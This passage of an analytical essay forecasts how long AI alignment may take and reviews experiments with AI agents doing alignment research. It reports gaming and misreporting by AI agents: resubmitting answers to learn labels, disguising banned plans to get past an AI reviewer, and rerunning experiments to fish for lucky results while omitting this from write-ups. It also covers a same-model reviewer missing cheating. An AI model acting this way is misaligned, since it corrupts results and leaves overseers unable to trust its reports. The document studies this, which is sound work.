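Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised computing power. It got a far smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious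 ideas.

OpenAI's promise was vague. It had offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been only about 0.6% of the company's total in the fourth year.

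The four-year figure is therefore nearly useless as a test of how hard alignment is. It applied to a team that had certain resources and kept working until 2027. OpenAI met neither condition, so nobody knows whether such a team would have succeeded. Anthropic has made some progress on Leike's second and third milestones by building automated researchers that can reduce well-understood faults in small models, but partial success by a different group neither confirms nor refutes the original estimate.

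The episode is more informative about plans. Suppose a four-year project has a 60% chance of success if it runs to the end, but each year there is a 20% chance that its sponsor gives up. The project then has a 41% chance of running for all four years and about a 25% chance of success. The 25% figure is relevant to forecasting when alignment will be solved, and the 60% figure to estimating how difficult it is.

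### The plan in 2024

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) describes the three-step plan that many people in AI safety were hoping for two years earlier. First, AI companies would gain time by promising to pause if their models became too dangerous. Researchers would then develop AI systems that could make their work two or three times faster, along with methods good enough to keep those systems under control. Finally, people would use this help to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The last step received the least thought, and many hoped to improvise it.

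The plan had no dated milestones, so the author could only compare expectations with what happened. A commenter objected that it was the plan of one group of researchers, not of the whole field.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* judges that the first step has mostly failed. Most companies made weaker promises than Anthropic, which then loosened its own. AI also progressed so fast that the author could not rule out programming being almost completely automated by 2028, which left less time for everything else. The US government turned against AI safety as a cause, and the field came to depend heavily on one company, Anthropic.

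The author found that none of the ambitious technical research programmes had paid off in a major way. These included attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and to build AI scientists that do not act as agents. This fits the delays in Wentworth's theoretical work, although two years is a short time to judge such programmes.

Other things went better than expected. The third part of *Have we already lost?* reports that simple methods, which developers adjust by trial and error, had kept working on more capable models than some people had predicted. Models had not developed coherent long-term goals or deliberately sabotaged their developers, and the reasoning they wrote down was still fairly honest. Pachocki, however, wrote in the same year that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. Even so, anyone who predicted in 2024 that these methods would already have broken down was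 too pessimistic.

### When the answer comes early

Forecasters sometimes badly overestimate how long a difficult project will take. In 1901, after a discouraging season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights two years later.

Some optimists conclude that a problem can feel the same to the people working on it whether the solution is a year or decades away, so researchers who feel stuck on alignment might be closer to solving it than they think. One reader argued in support that experts mostly judge a field's prospects by the ideas they have already tried, while the solution is likely to come from an idea that nobody has tested.

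The argument gives a reason to distrust the feeling of being stuck, but it doesn't make an early solution likely. If researchers feel equally stuck one year and fifty years before a solution, they may feel the same two hundred years before one. Alignment researchers also have no test for superintelligence equivalent to the ones the Wrights had for flight. The Wrights could easily check their progress by testing small wings in a wind tunnel they had built and correcting their figures for lift, and nobody could dispute the result when the aeroplane left the ground.

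Claude's 11-day translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean is a newer example. The mathematicians who had expected it to take years may have been right about how much work it was for people, but they didn't foresee that AI would soon be able to do it. An estimate of alignment in human researcher-years could likewise be right about the amount of work and still give the wrong date, at least for the parts that a computer can check.

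### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. They thought it happened because planners imagine the steps of the task at hand and pay too little attention to how long comparable tasks took.

In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their first prediction and a week longer than their worst-case prediction.

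Part of the problem is that plans have several steps. Leike's schedule had three: techniques by the second year, an automated researcher by the third and a solution by the fourth. If each step had a 70% chance of being on time once the previous one was done, the whole plan would have only a 34% chance of finishing on schedule. Each step's date may seem reasonable when checked separately, even though the project will probably miss the final date.

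Applying the students' ratio to Wentworth's estimate would lengthen it from eight years to about thirteen, and move his finishing date from 2029 to 2034. That correction is too precise, because the students knew what a finished thesis looked like and had seen other people finish one, whereas Wentworth is looking for a theory that may need ideas nobody has had. If it does, he could overrun his estimate by far more than 60%.

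The planning fallacy also mainly affects people who predict their own work. Buehler and his colleagues found that outsiders did not share the students' optimism. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to add time to the schedule of a team that is raising money or recruiting, but little reason to raise Dearnaley's total for the whole field or the centuries that Yudkowsky and Soares talk about. Even predictions about one's own work can be too long, as Wright's estimate of fifty years was.

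### How far can this record correct a new estimate?

Suppose a forecaster had five finished projects that were truly comparable with alignment, and knew how late each had been. If nothing sets alignment apart from those five, there is a 1 in 6 chance that it will run later than all of them, and a 1 in 6 chance that it will do better than all of them. The range of past results would then include the new one only two-thirds of the time. In general, *n* past cases give a range that includes the next one with probability

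(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

A forecaster who wanted 95% confidence would need 39 cases. Fewer than five past AI targets qualify, because hardly any had both a clear criterion for completion and a team that carried out the plan.

The famous cases are also a selected sample. Suppose researchers expect each of 100 projects to take ten years, and ninety finish in five to twenty years while ten take more than fifty. Readers who hear only about those ten would believe that researchers usually underestimate by a factor of five or more, even though nine out of ten estimates were right to within a factor of two. Overly pessimistic forecasts are selected in the same way. Wright told the story of his fifty-year forecast in a 1908 speech, after he had become famous for flying, while someone who correctly said in 1901 that a problem would take fifty years had no such story to tell.

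A record this thin is a better reason to widen the range around an estimate than to multiply the estimate. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for alignment is ten years, with an 80% chance that the answer lies between five and twenty, and these beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the width of the curve on that scale stretches the 80% range to between two and a half and forty years. The best guess stays at ten. The chance of needing more than twenty years rises from 10% to 26%, and so does the chance of finishing within five, though people who cite past failures usually mention only the first change.

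There is some case for also moving the best guess, depending on the kind of work. Ambitious theory by small human teams has gone more slowly than the researchers hoped at MIRI, in Wentworth's research and in the programmes that the 2024 plan relied on. These groups share many ideas and people, so they count as fewer than three independent failures, but no comparable work in alignment theory has finished early. A new schedule for such work probably needs extra years. Where researchers can measure the result, as with faults in current models or proofs in Lean, several recent results have come sooner than expected, and routinely adding years could make the estimate worse.

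## What have AI systems achieved as alignment researchers?

OpenAI disbanded its alignment team before the team could build the automated alignment researcher it had planned. Anthropic has since tested two versions, one in an April 2026 study and one in an August study, and both beat what human researchers had come up with for the same problems. But Anthropic chose problems that a computer could score, and AI agents have done much worse on research questions without a score.

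### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, which was on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak model represents people, and the strong one represents a future AI that is smarter than they are. If the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes, it will do no better. Ideally, it works out the task from the labels and does it better than the weak model can.

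The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*).

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model answers 65% correctly after learning from the teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25.

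The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

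Two researchers working eight-hour days for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in the August study, those hours would cost about $17,000. By this rough count, Anthropic got a far better result from the agents for about the same money.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. It submitted ideas to a server, which returned a PGR for each one. Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Scherer's warning about similar parallel attempts seems to apply strongly to copies of a single model.

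The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. When Anthropic told them to propose ideas, write a plan, write code and so on in a fixed order, they rushed into full experiments. When they could choose their own steps, they first ran small tests of the assumptions behind an idea.

### Do the April methods work elsewhere?

Anthropic tried the agents' best method on two tasks they had not worked on. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, still double the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

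When tested on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, one of the agents' methods improved the result by half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's announcement says this was the agents' most effective method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the technical account is right, the 0.97 method has not been tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4's own judgements badly. The test leaves no evidence that the agents' ideas work on large models, though a single failure with one method can't show that they work only on small ones.

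The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others changed one answer at a time and resubmitted, learning the correct label from whether their score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheats it found. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

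Unlimited attempts at the same test tend to inflate the best score, even without deliberate cheating. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had developed the method on another task.

The researchers could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct answers. People supervising a superintelligence on questions they can't answer could not calculate one, so they would have to trust that a method which worked on smaller models still worked. Sonnet 4 is a mild example of how that trust could be misplaced. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help to train AI researchers to judge work that has no answer key, but the April experiment did not test this.

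### Ten faults in small models

In August, Chen and colleagues tried the more practical problem of retraining models with known faults. They used open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and worked on one fault at a time. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 shared results for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

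Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks per fault, by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40% rather than 57%. A method that failed to improve the model's score on even one benchmark scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

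| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
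| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents made progress on all ten faults, but on four of them more than half of the gap remained. The top method for each fault also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the retrained models behaved better in nearly all the conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

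The agents mostly adapted known techniques. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% followed the approach of one earlier paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. In a single trial, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy without the survey of earlier research they normally read, compared with 29% with it. Fixing faults like these may mostly require applying known techniques quickly.

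### Against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written about at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better than the human ideas on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

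The people could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, a result after which a researcher would normally change something and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison was not direct and that more experienced people at leading laboratories might have done better.

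Choosing the best of 150 results also favors lucky measurements. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest measured score would average about 63%. The results on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' improvements were real, but their margin over the human ideas may have been smaller than it looked.

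An AI reviewer later checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39 (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method had been among the top three methods for its fault.

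The true rate could be higher, because the final reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, was the same model as the agents and may have missed the same things. The agents were also not trying very hard to avoid detection, and an agent that did try hard could do much more damage to the results.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Leike's plan requires each AI to align a somewhat better successor, and Chen and colleagues ran a small test of that step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by Epoch AI's index. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten faults together without making any significantly worse.

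After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the gap in the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

This is the most encouraging result in either study, because it involved a commercial model and the kind of handover that would matter. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score in the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only ten faults. The early version had also had some alignment training already. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Hubinger expects the most dangerous kind of misalignment to develop.

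### Research without a score

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need to be good at judging which ideas are promising if they can try enough of them cheaply. This can work when a server identifies which idea worked best. But in most research, someone has to decide what to measure, whether the evidence is good enough, and when to give up on an approach.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. One of the questions, how far people can control the personas a language model adopts, was close to alignment.

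The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had chosen reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small and badly designed tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They repeatedly asked an AI reviewer for comments, and it never recommended acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

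The AI reviewer noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised. This doesn't show that it could score open-ended work automatically, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found a few minor results interesting. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them, which may have made their reviews harsher. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

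In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

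Both agents reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Researchers therefore had to check every claim themselves.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the paper's result, although both had probably seen the paper during training. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Lack of originality was therefore not the only difficulty, since the models fell short even with the right idea.

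Other recent tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average on Epoch AI's own work, which included planning research projects. A month later, Hong (2026) reported that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

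These results will soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But the gap between scored and unscored work has lasted through several generations of models in 2026, and Wentworth and Soares think alignment depends on the unscored work.

### How much researcher time did the agents save?

Neither Anthropic experiment directly measured this, which would require knowing how long people would have taken to get the same result. The two researchers in the April experiment stopped after seven days with a PGR of 0.23. They might have reached 0.97 in another month, or they might never have reached it.

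In the August study, five agents worked for 6.4 hours each, a total of 32 agent-hours. At $4 an hour, this cost about $130, not counting chips for training. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on an idea cost $1,200. By this rough comparison, the agents replaced about a day of work at roughly a ninth of the price for the narrow job of finding one method as good as an experienced person's untested proposal.

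The agents made a much wider search practical, but they did not replace work that people would otherwise have done. Trying all 1,601 methods at eight hours each would have taken people more than six researcher-years, and no laboratory would have paid them to try 150 ways of fixing one fault in a small model. The value of the wider search depends on how much better the winning method is than the one people would have used.

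Wen and colleagues also put substantial effort into making their tests hard to cheat, which the $18,000 does not include. Suppose a researcher would need 200 hours to search for a better method. If agents do the search, but the researcher spends 100 extra hours making the test secure and 40 checking the winning methods, the researcher saves 60 hours, whether the agents work for 800 hours or 8,000.

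Checking AI systems' research may be quick or slow. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than inventing them would have taken. In the Epoch AI test, misleading reports made checking a large part of the work. Anthropic warns that future ideas may be harder for people to follow, which would make checking even slower.

Saving time on one kind of task also speeds up the field only as far as the remaining tasks allow. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise. Models are not yet much help in designing evaluations. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new ones, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

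METR also tried to estimate AI's effect on a whole company. After 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level.

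The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

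It also measures how fast models become more capable, not how fast people learn to align them. Anthropic says that alignment research more often involves problems with no clear measure of success, so AI may be speeding it up less. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for alignment research.

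## How far could AI researchers shorten the remaining work?

METR tentatively estimated that AI had raised the pace at Anthropic to about 1.8 times its previous level. If AI did the same for alignment research, twenty years of work would still take about eleven. People who expect a much larger speedup are thinking of AI that can do a researcher's whole job. Such AI would have several advantages over any human team.

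### Numbers, speed and memory

The most obvious advantage of AI researchers is how many could work at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

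Dearnaley's figures imply that alignment would take a total of 100,000 researcher-years. Twenty million researchers would supply that in less than two days, or in six months if only 1% of them worked on alignment. This calculation is generous because it assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, uses all the chips on which OpenAI now runs models for its customers, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

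Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up only parallel work, but faster thinking also shortens serial work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. At that speed, one of the 25-year serial pieces in Soares's model would take ten months if it were all thinking. If a tenth of the 25 years were spent waiting for experiments or people, it would take a little over three years.

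AI researchers could also avoid much of the delay that Brooks attributed to adding people to a late project. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a new copy can begin with the same knowledge as existing ones. Copies can also share code and experiment records without years of training.

Anthropic's agents already cost far less than its human researchers, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. They add that ability may matter more than numbers, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, each improvement in the AI could speed up research more than a calculation based on headcount suggests.

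### How many years could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all research on AI and starts improving its own software. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They thought thirty years of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new kind of AI.

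Their results depend on how much faster software improves at first (their median guess is eight times), whether improvement then speeds up or slows down, and how much better software can get before reaching its limits. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also used it to judge *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They convert its median forecast to about six years of progress in eight months, which is faster than their own median forecast but within the range they consider plausible.

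Chan and colleagues extrapolate from past AI research. They use a quantity *r*, which compares how strongly progress responds to extra research with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. On their central figures, each takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

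4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But this calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. The value of *r* is also uncertain. It comes from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down instead.

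All these figures are for making AI more capable, not for aligning it. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments or make sure they are safe, which is a large part of the work in alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because the results of capabilities research are easier to measure. The forecast is based on only about a week's thought, but the reason for it is good.

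### The tenth that stays slow

If an alignment programme would take people thirty years, with each step waiting for the one before, and AI learned to do 90% of the work instantly, the programme would still take three years. This follows from Amdahl's law, because the other 10% would take as long as before. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the work that AI can do.

| Share of the work AI can do | Time if AI does its share ten times faster | Time if AI does its share instantaneously |
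|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 99.9% | 3 years | 11 days |

In the bottom rows, raising the share of the work AI can do by less than one percentage point cuts the time needed from months to days. Nobody can estimate the share that precisely for alignment, so a forecast that thirty years' work will take a few weeks is mostly a guess about how much of the last 1% AI can do.

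Some of the slow tenth may be time spent waiting for machines. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a programme that needed twelve three-month runs in a row would take at least three years. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways to reduce this wait, such as repeatedly improving one model instead of training a new one each time, but they do not know how much these could help. The rest may be work that needs human judgement.

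The remaining tenth can also shrink during the programme. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their economic model if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In the alignment example, if the pace of the remaining work doubled after the first year, people would finish the three years of work in two.

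Amdahl's law assumes that no amount of fast work can replace the slow work. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. For instance, a thousand extra experiments might make one difficult judgement easier, and the programme would then take less than three years. But a large volume of AI research would give people more to check, and the slow tenth would grow.

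### Can millions of researchers divide the work?

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, points out that this doesn't work in research, because a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

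Economists' usual models do allow for diminishing returns, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding improvements, making them and testing them. He therefore adds a limit that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time without wasting effort. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. In simplified form,

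effective research = min(*R*, *P*),

where *R* is the amount of research labour and other resources available, and *P* is the most that people or AI systems can put to use at once with current tools. If *P* is 100,000 researchers, a company gains nothing by running 20 million, and would do better to find ways to raise *P*.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly *P* rises:

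- If *P* rises at least as fast as *R*, the limit makes no difference, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If *P* rises more slowly than *R* but faster than the technology that the researchers are improving, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If *P* rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

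If *P* grows slowly, a thirty-year alignment programme could run at perhaps five times its old pace and take six years, no matter how many more copies a company can afford.

One reason for the limit is that experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. A training run is a long chain of calculations, most of which depend on the result of an earlier one. More chips let researchers run more chains side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each chain finish sooner. Researchers also cannot skip the sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store.

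Another reason is that copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In April, Anthropic's agents settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points.

A standard statistical formula shows how much similarity can cost when many agents estimate the same thing, such as how dangerous a model is. If the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*, then *n* agents are worth

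*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are worth about nine, and a million are worth ten. Trammell expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones eventually, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain.

He does not claim that these limits will delay an intelligence explosion. AI researchers may be so much easier to coordinate than people that replacing people with them causes a large one-time jump in *P*. But he says that hardly anyone has studied how fast *P* can grow. He proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better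 coordination tools postpone that point. The problem also gets harder as the agents solve more of it, so the experimenters would have to separate that effect from the effect of duplicated work.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that *P* may already be high for some mathematics, since about 10,000 agents helped to find the answer in 88 hours. But one run does not show how long 1,000 agents would have taken. Trammell's experiment would answer such questions for problems with a clear score, but it would be much less informative about the parts of alignment that lack one.

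### Work with a score and work without one

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, researchers use a score to tell whether a change helped, as when developers try to make a model flatter its users less often. In normal science, they have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can judge an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. Most philosophy is conceptual, and so is some alignment research, such as working out what an agent is or planning for systems that nobody can test yet.

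Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, and experiments on AI are fast and often need less computing power than research on capabilities. He is more worried about conceptual research, where even human experts often disagree.

He hopes AI could run an enormous number of experiments on how to judge conceptual work. For example, physicists who know little string theory could try to reproduce a recent result in the field with help from an AI that has never seen that result. If they succeeded, their method of supervision would have worked on research they could not judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

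Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if there is no clear test. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and these can be part of work that looks crisp. For example, an AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic test and how to interpret the results.

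An AI researcher may also make mistakes that a person would not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being watched for scheming. Reviewers may miss such errors because human researchers rarely make them.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers may not discover a serious mistake until after they have released a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that people will be confident in a wrong solution than that AI researchers will fail to find one, because after a failure people would at least know that they need more time. AI could greatly shorten the time needed to produce a persuasive case for safety without greatly shortening the time needed to produce a correct one.

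Even without such errors, the time people need to check AI's work could limit how much it speeds up research. If a study would take a person 100 hours to carry out and 5 to check, AI can make that person at most 20 times as productive, however fast it works. A new theory of agency that would take as long to develop might take 50 hours to check, which lowers the maximum to two times. A computer does nearly all the checking for a proof in Lean, so checking puts almost no limit on the speedup.

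Scalable oversight is meant to reduce this burden, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when each is uncertain and their errors are related. They suggest training AI to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring it on how well another AI can predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone. People could then check a handful of studies instead of thousands, although nobody yet knows whether the new studies would preserve the evidence that matters.

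Deciding what to study may be harder to speed up. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and choosing which of them matter. Africa wrote in March that AI was unlikely to replace human judgement at this within 18 months. The proofs that AI has found since then fit this view, because people had posed the questions long before.

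Capability researchers also have to judge work without a clear score, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. Companies want AI that can plan business strategies and do biology, so they have strong reasons to learn how to judge such work, and alignment researchers could use their methods. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue and can recover from failure, neither of which is true of alignment. Carlsmith accepts much of this, expects mistakes in alignment to do more harm, and thinks the methods could arrive too late to help.

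### Can people trust the first AI researcher?

Filan suggested to Leike that the plan can seem circular, because people would have to align the AI researcher before it could help with alignment. Carlsmith replies that this first system, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), only needs to be good and trustworthy enough to do alignment research under supervision. People who could align a superintelligence could also align this system, and they may be able to align it even if they can't align a superintelligence.

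Building an AI alignment researcher may not require much conceptual research. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI physicist, which does not require its makers to do a lot of physics first. He is cautiously optimistic that the kind of experiments researchers already do will be enough, but he does not rule out that people will first need a major new idea.

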